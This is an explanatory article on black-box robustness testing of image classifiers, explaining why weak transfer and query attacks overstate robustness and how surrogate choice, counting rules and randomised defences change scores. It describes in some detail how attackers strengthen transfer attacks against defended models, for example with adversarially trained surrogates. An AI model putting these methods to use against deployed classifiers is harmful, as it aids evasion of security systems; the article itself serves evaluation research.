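# How weak black-box tests overestimate the robustness of image classifiers

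## What does a black-box robustness test measure, and in which direction can it err?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "washing machine" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose answers depend on millions of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training the network on labelled pictures. These networks do well on ordinary photographs but often fail on ones that someone has altered to mislead them. An *adversarial example* is an image changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In a robustness test, a tester tries to build such images and counts how often the classifier still gives the right label.

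Many testers work without access to the classifier's weights, because the owner keeps them private or because a real attacker would not have them. Such a *black-box* test typically errs by making the classifier appear more robust than it is. The reason can be proved in two lines once the terms are defined.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed a photograph of a washing machine and pointed a phone running an image-recognition app at the printout. The app labelled it "washer". It then mislabelled printed copies with slightly altered pixels, although the researchers had made the alterations without access to the app's model.

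Random noise is far less effective than an adversarial change at causing misclassification, even when the noise is much stronger, so testers need an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for one.

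### The rules of a test

Every test needs a limit on how much the attacker can change an image, called the *perturbation budget* and usually written as ε. A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 4 steps, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. This is an ℓ∞ budget, which caps the largest single change; other budgets cap the overall size of the change. Kurakin and colleagues kept their later experiments to 16 steps or fewer, which people see as slight noise, if they notice it at all. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses the same budget for its benchmark of black-box attacks. A robustness score means little without its budget, since a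 larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, and more.

The budget is part of the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack, which is harder). The definitions below assume an untargeted attack.

The attacker's knowledge makes the larger difference. In a *white-box* test, the attacker can use the weights of the *target model*, the classifier under test, to compute the gradient. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image would increase the classifier's error. The attack that needs the least computation calculates the gradient once and changes every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the error. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one,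 and bring any value that has exceeded the budget back within it.

A black-box attacker sees at most the target's outputs, so it has to find a harmful change to the image without access to the target's weights. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker builds adversarial images on a *surrogate model*, a substitute classifier with open weights, and submits them to the target, hoping they also fool it. In a *query attack*, the attacker sends an image to the target, adjusts the image based on the output, and tries again. Some attacks combine the two methods, for example by using a surrogate to choose the starting image for the queries.

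The word "black-box" covers a wide range of attackers, so two black-box scores are comparable only if the testers gave their attackers the same access. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks and sorts them by whether the attacker may query the target before the final attempt, how much each answer reveals (only the winning label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them), and the amount and quality of relevant data the attacker starts with. The attackers range from someone who writes malware without ever being able to try it on the victim's scanner to someone who owns a device with the model locked in encrypted hardware and can query it without limit. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also covers white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability in separate sections.

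### Counting the survivors

*Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the target still classifies correctly under attack. In an invented test with 1,000 images, the target correctly labels 920 clean images, 800 under attack A, and 700 under attack B. It labels 640 correctly under both attacks when they are tried separately. Any image that the target mislabels when clean counts as wrong under every attack, because the attacker could submit it unchanged.

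The clean accuracy is 92%. The robust accuracy is 80% under A, 70% under B and 64% under the pair. The joint figure is lower than 70% because A breaks 60 images that B leaves intact. With the same separate scores, the joint figure could have ranged from 58%, if the two attacks had broken entirely different images, to 70%, if B had broken every image that A did.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the joint figure, which takes the worst result for each image over all the attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a widely used package of three white-box attacks and one query attack. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. The gain over the best single attack is usually smaller than in the invented example. In Croce and Hein's main results, it is under one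 percentage point for most models. The largest gain is about two points, for a model with 29.10% accuracy under the best single attack and 26.93% under all four. The greater benefit is that the other attacks can make up for one that fails. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which one attack or another failed dramatically while at least one of the rest worked.

*Attack success rate* is the other common score, and it is less standard than it sounds. It is the share of attacked images that the target gets wrong, but papers differ on which images belong in the count. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers require the target to have classified the original image correctly and others do not. Here are three counting rules applied to the same 1,000 images:

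| Counting rule | Attack A | Attack B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong labels, out of all 1,000 images | 20.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| New errors, out of the 920 images right when clean | 13.0% | 23.9% | 30.4% |
| Changed labels, out of all 1,000 images | 12–20% | 22–30% | 28–36% |

The attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed usually start from correctly classified images. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) still does this, selecting 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images before attacking any. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), on medical imaging, instead generates adversarial examples for the entire test set. Djilani and colleagues use the last rule in the table and count any change of label as a success. Under this rule, the 80 images that the target already got wrong count if the attack moves them from one wrong label to another, which is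 why the table gives ranges. Djilani and colleagues point out that this success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only when the clean accuracy is 100%.

For transfer attacks, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines another measure, a "fooling rate" whose denominator is the number of images that fooled the surrogate. (Its glossary uses the term more loosely, for the percentage of images that the target misclassifies.) Suppose attack A fooled its surrogate on 500 of the 1,000 images, and that those 500 include all 200 that the target gets wrong. The fooling rate is then 40%. The same run of attack A could therefore be reported as 12%, 13%, 20% or 40%, depending on the definition used.

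There is a respectable motive for leaving out the images that were wrong from the start. Robust accuracy mixes two things, how good the classifier is and how well it withstands attack, and Djilani and colleagues chose the success rate in order to compare models of unequal clean accuracy. But the success rate can mislead in its own way. Imagine a second classifier that gets only 700 of the clean images right and 640 right under both attacks. Its success rate on initially correct images is 60 out of 700, or 8.6%, against 30.4% for the first classifier, and yet the two give the right label to the same number of attacked images. A reader who has the clean accuracy can convert one score into the other:

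$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{success rate on initially correct images})$$

For the first classifier that is 0.92 × (1 − 0.304) = 0.64. The conversion also requires that everyone used the same images. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) got a different figure for one defence than its designers had published. The designers had tested on images that every model in a group classified correctly, while Uesato and colleagues had picked 1,000 images at random.

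### Why any attack gives only an upper bound

All these scores describe what particular attacks achieved. What a tester would like to know is whether *any* permitted change to an image makes the classifier fail. Uesato and colleagues wrote down the difference. They define the *adversarial risk* of a classifier $m_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ as

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

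Here $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, both drawn from the data $D$; $N_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of versions of $x$ permitted by the budget; and $\ell$ is a penalty for errors. The supremum is the largest penalty over the permitted versions, and the expectation averages it over the data. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $L$ is the share of images with at least one permitted version that the classifier gets wrong, and $1-L$ is the *worst-case robust accuracy*.

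A test replaces the supremum with whatever a particular attacker $f$ manages to find:

$$\hat L(\theta,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),y)\big].$$

In this notation the attacker receives the weights $\theta$. A transfer attacker has to do without them. The gap between the two risks is what Uesato and colleagues call the classifier's *obscurity* to that attacker:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

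In terms of accuracy, obscurity is the reported robust accuracy minus the worst-case robust accuracy. It is large when the attacker fails to find many of the classifier's adversarial examples.

Measured robustness cannot be lower than true robustness. For each test image $x$, let $r(x)$ be 1 if the target labels every image in $N_\epsilon(x)$ correctly, and 0 otherwise. Let $r_f(x)$ be 1 if the target labels the attacked image correctly, and 0 otherwise.

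1. The attacked image is itself a member of $N_\epsilon(x)$, so $r(x)=1$ implies $r_f(x)=1$, and therefore $r(x)\le r_f(x)$ for every image.
2. Averaging over the images preserves the inequality, so the worst-case robust accuracy is at most the robust accuracy under $f$.

The same argument applies to several attacks used together, so adding an attack can lower the joint robustness figure but never raise it. The bound fails if some of the attacker's images exceed the budget or are changed so much that the original label is no longer correct. The argument also assumes that the classifier is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same image the same label.

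In the invented test, then, the worst-case robust accuracy is at most 64%. A tester who had run only attack A and published 80% would have overestimated it by at least 16 points, and by more if a third attack could break more images. Uesato and colleagues make the general point that nobody can compute the adversarial risk or the obscurity directly, but every new attack gives a lower limit on both. When they applied stronger attacks to published defences, some of the gaps exceeded 60 points.

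A test cannot check every permitted image because there are too many. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. At a budget of 4/255, most of them can take nine values each, so the number of permitted images has more than 143,000 digits. Djilani and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

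For some classifiers, usually ones designed with this in mind, a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein report one such model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its designers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of less than one point. Without a proof, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to the accuracy measured under the best attack.

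A high score can mean that the classifier has few adversarial examples or that it has many and the attacker missed them. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the test would have detected adversarial examples if they existed. Transfer attacks are unreliable at detecting them because an image that fools the surrogate may not fool a different model, however long the attacker spends on it. An unprotected classifier can therefore score anywhere between zero and its clean accuracy, depending on how closely the surrogate resembles it.

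### Worst change or best attacker

The upper bound concerns the worst permitted change to an image. People who commission black-box tests often have another quantity in mind: how the classifier would fare against the most capable attacker who has only limited access, say 1,000 queries and no weights. Call this the *limited-access robust accuracy*. It can be much higher than the worst-case figure, since an adversarial example may exist and be beyond the reach of anyone without the weights. In symbols, for any attack $a$ that the limited attacker could actually carry out,

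$$R_{\text{worst case}}\;\le\;R_{\text{limited access}}\;\le\;R_a.$$

A weak black-box test overestimates both a classifier's worst-case robust accuracy and its accuracy against the best attacker without the weights. Suppose the first is 30% and the second is 55%. A poor transfer attack that leaves accuracy at 80% overestimates the first by 50 percentage points and the second by 25. The 80% figure can't be defended on the grounds that the test imitated a real attacker, because a real attacker might be more skilled.

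A test can underestimate robustness only for the limited-access quantity. If a white-box test of the same classifier leaves 35% accuracy, that figure is 5 points too high for the worst case and 20 points too low for the outsider. A black-box test can also give too low a figure for the outsider if the laboratory gives its attacker information that the outsider would not have. The joint figure of 64% in the invented test is a small example, because the attacker can reach it only by submitting both versions of an image or by knowing in advance which one will work. An attacker with one attempt per image and no such knowledge would do best to use B every time, which leaves 70%.

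Researchers disagree somewhat about which kind of robustness deserves attention. Suya and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the more practical threat to many deployed systems, since outsiders seldom get the weights. Carlini and colleagues start from the cryptographic principle that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works, and they observe that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. Testers who claim only to cover outsiders can legitimately measure robustness to attackers with limited access. But running a handful of attacks gives them only an upper bound on that robustness, just as it does for worst-case robustness.

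### What the margin of error covers

Test reports often attach a margin of error to the score. For 64% of 1,000 images, the usual 95% interval is

$$0.64\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times0.36}{1000}}\approx0.64\pm0.03,$$

or roughly 61% to 67%. The margin answers a narrow question: how far the score might have moved if the tester had drawn a different 1,000 images from the same source and run attacks A and B on those.

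The confidence interval does not account for attacks other than A and B. Suppose a third attack, C, breaks 200 of the 640 surviving images. The joint robust accuracy drops to 44%, which is 17 points below the bottom of the interval, even though the tester made no statistical mistake. Testing more images would not have helped. With 50,000 images, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points, but it still applies only to accuracy against A and B.

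A classifier's score on randomly chosen clean photographs is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, too high in some samples and too low in others but right on average. Its score under one attack tends to overestimate its worst-case robust accuracy, by an unknown amount. So only the upper end of the interval applies to the worst case. The tester can be fairly confident that the worst-case robust accuracy is no higher than about 67%, but has no grounds for saying that it is above 61%.

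### When the classifier is randomised

Some defences add random noise to the image, or clean it with a random process, before classifying it. The same image can then get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next, so taking the worst result per image can be misleading.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) show in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that if a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent run, it labels the image correctly on all $N$ runs with probability $p^N$. For $p=0.9$, the chance of 20 correct labels in 20 runs is only 12%, even though the attacker never changes the image.

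Now let A and B be two useless attacks that leave every image at $p=0.9$. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 90%. Taking the worst result per image gives 81%, because the classifier has two chances to misclassify each image. That figure is correct if the threat model allows two attempts, but it understates robust accuracy by nine percentage points if the threat model allows only one.

Croce and Hein handle randomised classifiers by averaging over five runs and taking, for each image, the attack that does better on average. This reduces the effect, but part of it remains if the same five runs are used both to choose the attack and to compute the score. With the two useless attacks, the score would still be about 83%. Scoring the chosen images on fresh runs removes the remaining effect.

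*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) does score attacks on fresh runs, and its results show how much this can change measured robustness. It mainly studies DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. DiffPure's designers had reported 70.64% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. An attack called DiffAttack later lowered the published figure to 46.88%, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-evaluation at 45.83%. Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack themselves, saved the images it produced, and classified each one using 50 fresh random runs. Robust accuracy was then 61.57%. They warn that counting an image as broken at its first failed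 run can overstate an attack, though the two DiffAttack figures come from separate experiments, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap. Pooling 50 runs also makes the classifier steadier than cleaning each image once, and its clean accuracy was 93.33%, against 89.00% for a single run. Their own attack, which used exact gradients, lowered robust accuracy to 42.75% on the same 50-run count. The published 46.88% was therefore still too high, even though DiffAttack's images did not support a figure that low when scored on fresh runs.

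## How much does the result depend on the surrogate model?

The choice of surrogate can change a transfer score by tens of percentage points. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built adversarial images on two surrogates using projected gradient descent (PGD), a basic attack that takes many small gradient steps. They tested both sets on undefended ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 16/255. Images built on a standard ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, fooled the classifiers 6.2% of the time on average. The other surrogate was a Swin-B, a network of the newer transformer type, which had undergone *adversarial training*, meaning training on adversarial examples generated during the process. Images built on it fooled the classifiers 78.5% of the time.

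Every model had labelled the test images correctly before the attack, so the targets' robust accuracy on those images is about 94% with the first surrogate and about 22% with the second. A tester who had only the ResNet-50 would have overestimated the targets' robustness by at least 72 percentage points.

### Why adversarial images transfer at all

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) traced transfer to the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. The loss, which training reduces and attackers try to increase, is a number that is large when a classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

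The first two quantities come out of a short calculation. Take an ℓ2 budget, which limits the overall length of the change to ε. Write $g$ for the gradient of the target's loss at the image and $\hat g$ for the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker cannot see $g$, so the natural move is to go the full distance along $\hat g$:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}.$$

For a small change, the target's loss rises by roughly $g\cdot\delta$, which gives

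$$\Delta\ell\;\approx\;\epsilon\,\frac{g\cdot\hat g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}\;=\;\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights would move along $g$ itself and raise the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 70%, and a white-box step would raise its loss by 2. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so raising it by Δ multiplies the probability by $e^{-\Delta}$. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.8 raises the loss by 1.6, which lowers the correct label's probability to 14%, so some other label will usually win. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.2. The correct label keeps a probability of 57%, more than all the others combined, and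 the tester records that the image survived the attack. The second surrogate would need eight times the budget to raise the loss as much as the first.

A cosine of 0.1 is still far above chance. In an image with 150,528 colour values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with any given gradient. This is why random noise is such a weak attack, and why even a mediocre surrogate works much better.

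Most of the tests discussed here use an ℓ∞ budget, for which the same reasoning gives

$$\Delta\ell\;\approx\;\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1\,(2a-1).$$

Here $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the target's gradient, and $a$ is the share of that sum from colour values where the target's and surrogate's gradients have the same sign. The transferred attack keeps 80% of the white-box effect when $a$ is 90%, but only 10% when $a$ is 55%.

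Demontis and colleagues' third quantity is how much the surrogate's loss at an image would change if someone retrained the surrogate on a different sample of the same data. It matters because attacks don't stop after one small step. Where the loss would change a lot, the attack is moving toward a peak in the loss that exists only because of one particular training run, and a separately trained target probably lacks that peak. Attacks on simpler surrogates with smoother losses tend to transfer better for this reason.

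The formula can't predict a success rate, because it is a first-order estimate and real losses are nonlinear. But it does separate two explanations for a low transfer score. The target's gradient may be small, which is a property of the target alone, or the cosine between the two models' gradients may be small, which depends on the surrogate too.

### Standard surrogates against defended targets

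Adversarial training affects both the size of the target's gradients and their alignment with the surrogate's. Wang and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers cluster much more tightly around zero than those of standard classifiers. Djilani and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between models' gradients over 1,000 ImageNet images and found that robust targets align better with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even when the architectures are very different. A tester who uses a standard surrogate to attack an adversarially trained target therefore faces both small target gradients and poor alignment.

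The RobustBlack benchmark runs 13 black-box attacks, nine that use transfer and four that use queries, on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Researchers had mostly demonstrated such attacks on undefended networks, often with larger limits. One of the strongest, LGV, trains the surrogate a little further at a high learning rate, saves 40 versions along the way and attacks those. With a standard surrogate, LGV changed the label on 87.39% of images for a standard ResNet-50, but on only 2.17% for a ResNet-18 that another team had adversarially trained in 2020.

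Those two targets differ in both architecture and training. The architecture did not cause the drop, because LGV's success rate also fell from 90.11% to under 3% in a separate experiment where both targets were ResNet-50s.

Djilani and colleagues then replaced the standard surrogates with adversarially trained ones. The effect is clearest for BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights based on the target's outputs. The table shows its success rates with both kinds of surrogate, alongside those of the mostly white-box AutoAttack package.

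| Target | BASES, standard surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% | not reported |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 2.36% | 11.95% | 50.53% |
| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L | 1.16% | 12.02% | 25.95% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% | 25.98% |
| Mixture of a robust and a standard network | 4.77% | 11.77% | 25.48% |

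Across 11 attacks and the four defended targets, switching from standard to robust surrogates raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 percentage points (6.42 in another passage of the paper). The average with standard surrogates was about 1.5%, so the switch made it roughly five times as high. Against the undefended ResNet-50, the same switch lowered the success rate by an average of 35.19 points.

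With a robust surrogate, LGV's success rate against the ResNet-18 rose only from 2.17% to 2.78%. To find out why, Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten of the versions that LGV had produced from the robust surrogate, and every one had a robust accuracy of 0%. LGV's extra training had removed the surrogate's robustness before the attack began. GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections without retraining it, left its versions with an average robust accuracy of 51.54%, and its success rate against the Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. An attack that retrains a well-chosen surrogate can therefore make it a poor match for the target.

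### How much of a low score is the defence?

The AutoAttack column allows a rough answer. An attacker with the weights can fool an undefended network on practically every image at 4/255; Wang and colleagues measured a 100% success rate for PGD on a standard ResNet-50. Against the Swin-L, AutoAttack has a success rate of 25.98%. The drop of about 74 points reflects the defence, or at least none of the attacks in AutoAttack get around it.

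The further fall from 25.98% to 1.26% is due to the test. Changing the surrogates recovers 11.29 of those 24.72 points, a little under half. The other 13.43 could come from a remaining mismatch between the robust surrogates and the target, or from images that only an attacker with the target's weights can break. RobustBlack does not separate these two explanations.

For the ResNet-18, the surrogates recover a smaller part, 9.59 of 48.17 points. There is some evidence that attackers with limited access could have recovered more of the rest. Square, a query attack that uses no surrogate, got 20.58% against this target with at most 1,000 queries per image. So the 2.36% from BASES with standard surrogates made the ResNet-18 look safer than it was, both against such attackers and in the worst case.

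One of the robust surrogates for BASES was a Swin-B made by the same team, with the same training recipe, as the Swin-L and the ConvNeXt-L it was used to attack. Few attackers will have a surrogate so similar to their target, but the effect does not depend on that similarity. With a single robust surrogate from an unrelated team, a version of PGD with momentum went from 0.51% to 8.94% against the Swin-L.

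Djilani and colleagues conclude that simple adversarial training is enough to stop most current black-box attacks. Their results support this for attacks used as released, with standard surrogates, but not for stronger attacks. Treating 1.26% as a measure of the Swin-L's overall vulnerability understates the risk by a factor of ten against a better-equipped outsider and by a factor of twenty against someone with the weights.

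The surrogate can also change which defence looks best. The defence in the last row of the table blends the outputs of a robust network and a standard one. Under BASES with standard surrogates, it looks like the weakest of the four defended targets. It does worse than even the ResNet-18, against which AutoAttack succeeds about twice as often. With robust surrogates, it looks marginally the strongest. Djilani and colleagues suggest that attacks built on standard surrogates exploit the standard network inside the mixture, which fits the cosine account.

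### Does a more robust surrogate transfer better?

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and the damage its attacks do to other models, although RobustBlack might suggest that a tester should pick the most robust surrogate available. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by robust accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and divided the ranking into ten equal bands. They drew one model at random from each band, used it as the surrogate for nine attacks and tested the resulting images on all the other defended models. For each attack, they correlated the surrogate's robust accuracy with the damage done to the targets. The coefficients ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

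This looks like a contradiction of RobustBlack, but it answers a different question. RobustBlack compared standard surrogates with adversarially trained ones. The ranking experiment compared defended surrogates with one another. When Fenaux and colleagues made RobustBlack's comparison themselves, they got RobustBlack's answer. They measured the accuracy that defended targets lost to each attack, averaged over all the attacks, with a standard surrogate and with the least robust, the middle and the most robust of their defended models:

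| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.54 points | 1.70 points |
| Least robust defended | 7.15 points | 3.41 points |
| Median defended | 9.00 points | 4.22 points |
| Most robust defended | 8.27 points | 4.38 points |

Replacing a standard surrogate with even the worst defended one at least doubles the average damage. Making the surrogate more robust after that adds little or nothing. Two of the weakest attacks did no better on ImageNet with defended surrogates, but the stronger attacks follow a pattern close to the one Djilani and colleagues found in RobustBlack. On ImageNet, VNI-FGSM, another refinement of PGD, lowered the accuracy of defended targets by 1.67 points with standard surrogates and 8.07 with the median defended one. In RobustBlack, the same attack's success rate against the Swin-L rose from 0.74% to 8.89%.

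The formula suggests a reason for the plateau. Robust accuracy measures how well the surrogate withstands attacks on itself, and a surrogate with higher robust accuracy does not necessarily have a gradient closer to the target's.

Fenaux and colleagues saw no consistent link with surrogate robustness in their ranking experiment, but the experiment is too small to rule one out. With only ten surrogates, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 0.9. All ten also came from the same dataset.

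Their results are more useful for a tester who does not know whether the target is defended. These are the target's error rates on CIFAR-10 under VNI-FGSM:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| Median defended surrogate | 29.82% | 29.47% |

Without any attack, the error rates are 5.98% for undefended targets and 12.28% for defended ones. Attacks made with a standard surrogate cause very high error rates on undefended targets but add little more than three points on defended ones. A tester who used them on a defended target would report a robust accuracy of 84%, which is at least 14 points too high. Attacks made with a defended surrogate produce an error rate of about 30% on both kinds of target. Their weakest result is therefore stronger than the standard surrogate's, but they badly understate how vulnerable an undefended target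 is.

Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice of surrogate as part of a game in which the attacker picks an attack and a type of surrogate while the defender picks a type of target. On ImageNet, the attacker's best strategy is to use a defended surrogate about 96% of the time. A tester has an easier problem because they can run both types of surrogate and report both results, but published benchmarks of transfer attacks have mostly used only standard surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with a standard surrogate lowered the defended targets' accuracy by 4.61 points, while the best attack with a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19 points.

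### What defended models have in common

Adversarially trained networks from different teams, with different architectures, can share adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because training for robustness pushes networks towards the same image features, so their remaining weak spots end up in similar places. To check, they marked each colour value in an image by whether the loss rises with the value, falls, or barely responds, and compared these maps across networks. The maps of robust networks agreed to some degree, but those of two standard networks, or of a standard and a robust network, had almost nothing in common.

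Transfer followed the same pattern at 4/255. PGD images built on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, despite the identical architecture. PGD transfer among four adversarially trained networks of different architectures succeeded on an average of 5.8% of images. OPS, a specialised transfer attack that had been the best of seven on undefended targets, reached 5.9%, so it gained only 0.1 percentage points over PGD when the surrogate was adversarially trained.

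The paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, overstates how well attacks transfer between adversarially trained classifiers. White-box PGD fooled the same four networks on 30.2% of images on average, so only about a fifth of the white-box effect carried over from one network to another. Most images that fool one network don't fool the next, but enough do to make a test that ignores the overlap unreliable.

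The subtitle fits purifiers better. A purifier is a component that tries to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it, by blurring it, compressing it or, like DiffPure, passing it through a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues attacked eight purifiers at 4/255, in each case through a different purifier that served as the surrogate. These are the success rates for some of the targets:

| Target purifier | Surrogate: blur by local averaging | Surrogate: small diffusion purifier |
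|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 13.2% | 91.2% |

A tester who attacked DiffPure using the blur as a surrogate would measure a robust accuracy of about 93% on images that DiffPure had labelled correctly. With the diffusion surrogate, the figure drops to 36%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the kinds of change that each purifier lets through. Many kinds survive a blur, so the attack spreads its budget over changes that a diffusion purifier then removes. An attack developed against a diffusion purifier relies on changes that survive it.

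These attackers had the large advantage of knowing the classifier's weights exactly, because the surrogate and the target used the same classifier behind the purifier. Wang and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the purifiers, and they point out that a shared classifier is not enough by itself, since the results through the blur were weak. But the high figures apply to an attacker who knows the classifier and lacks only the purifier. An outsider who knows neither would presumably do worse.

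The robust Swin-B at the start of this section was an excellent surrogate for undefended targets, which seems to clash with RobustBlack, where robust surrogates did poorly against an undefended ResNet-50. The budgets differ by a factor of four. An adversarially trained network is fooled only by fairly large changes, and at 16/255 such changes may damage the image enough to confuse any classifier. Wang and colleagues suspect this and therefore prefer 4/255. The comparison surrogates differ as well. RobustBlack used a standard wide ResNet against a ResNet, while Wang and colleagues tried their standard ResNet-50 on three networks of other designs. A robust surrogate looks better when the standard surrogate it is compared with is less similar to the target.

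### Pools of surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can use several surrogates at once and hope that one resembles it. In such an *ensemble attack*, each surrogate $i$ has a loss $\ell_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the attacker looks for the change that does the most damage to the weighted sum:

$$\delta(w)=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(x+\delta,\,y).$$

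Some of these attacks add a second step, in which the attacker submits the image, looks at the target's answer, adjusts the weights $w$ and builds a new image. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), which introduced BASES, described targeted attacks that succeeded against a variety of targets with 20 surrogates and an average of three queries. The method is appealing because it searches over 20 weights instead of about 150,000 colour values.

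*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tests this family of attacks under common conditions, with 15 attacks and 11 targets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to its abstract, there are 17 settings. Some use surrogates from the same architectural family as the target, some use surrogates from other families, and some use robust targets. The benchmark also includes baselines that give every surrogate a fixed, equal weight. In the original evaluations that Brau and colleagues list, the attacker's pool ranged from 3 surrogates to the 20 used in BASES.

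The attacks' success depended mostly on the pool of surrogate models. Attacks transferred well when the surrogates came from the target's own family and did much worse when they came from other families. Brau and colleagues attribute most of the gains that earlier researchers had credited to their algorithms to the surrogates' similarity to the target. The published methods did worse than the simple baselines, and none of them solved the problem of attacking robust targets.

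Brau and colleagues found that using queries to reweight the surrogate models adds little or nothing to an attack. An attacker who used queries only to check whether each new image worked, without changing the weights, did better than one who adjusted the weights after each failure. A low average number of queries is therefore weak evidence that the adjustment works. If the pool of surrogates contains a model closely related to the target, the first or second image will often succeed whatever the attacker does with the answers. The finding does not apply to attacks like Square, which use queries to search for the image itself.

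The list of surrogates in a robustness report is therefore as informative as the name of the attack. High robust accuracy under an ensemble attack is weak evidence of robustness if every surrogate is a standard convolutional network and the target is an adversarially trained transformer. The number of surrogates doesn't help much either, since the gradients of 20 near-copies of the wrong network all have roughly the same low cosine similarity to the target's gradient. When the target is a cloud service, the tester may not know which model family it belongs to.

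One response is to mix standard and adversarially trained surrogates, as Chen and colleagues did in 2023 with their Common Weakness Attack. The attack searches for images that lie near a peak of every surrogate's loss, in a region where those losses are fairly flat. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes the main practical drawback of ensemble attacks in general, which is that computing gradients for several models at the same time takes a lot of computing power.

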